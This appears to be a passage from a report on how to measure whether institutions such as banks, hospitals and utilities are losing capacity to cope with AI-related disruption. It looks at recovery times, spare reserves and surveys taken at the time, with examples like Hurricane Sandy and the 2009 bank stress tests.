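Recovery time is closer to what a forecaster needs, because how long an institution takes to recover from a small disruption is a rough estimate of its response time. If an institution takes longer each year to fix similar outages, it is probably losing capacity. The estimate may be too optimistic for a large disruption, when everyone needs the same specialists at once. One sector's recovery can also be misleading when that sector depends on others. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

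Counting unused reserves, such as empty beds, spare cash or staff with time to help, can overstate adaptive capacity. The reserves may be of the wrong kind. In the 2009 bank stress tests, nearly all the banks had enough total capital to pass, but ten had too little common equity. Reserves can also overlap, as when five hospitals each plan to call in the same agency nurses. Some exist only on paper, as when a firm has a procedure for running its payroll by hand that none of its current staff has tried.

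These signs work best when pressure builds gradually. A water company may have no backlog, quick recoveries and plenty of spare staff the day before a model that can attack it becomes available.

### Asking people at the time

Surveys can capture strain that doesn't appear in an institution's records, but their timing matters. People who describe a transition years later may remember it differently because they know how it ended. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have now surveyed British financial firms about AI four times, most recently for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Repeated surveys like these record answers at the time, so researchers can measure change without relying on anyone's memory.

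The most useful questions would be concrete, such as how many days behind a team is, or how many of its staff could do the work if the AI system failed. Researchers could also ask for the probability of a serious failure in the next year. If 30% of the firms that answered 10% went on to have one, that would be evidence of overconfidence. Nobody could reliably reconstruct the firms' estimates afterwards.

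Surveys from the time have their own errors. Firms may exaggerate their readiness to a regulator, frightened people may overstate the danger, and organisations that collapse don't answer the next round. But a dated answer stays the same when the public mood later changes, and researchers can compare it with other records from the same week.

The first round of measurement should come before the disruption, to provide the baseline that the French lockdown surveys lacked. Researchers still have time to collect a baseline in courts, hospitals and schools that have barely started using AI agents.
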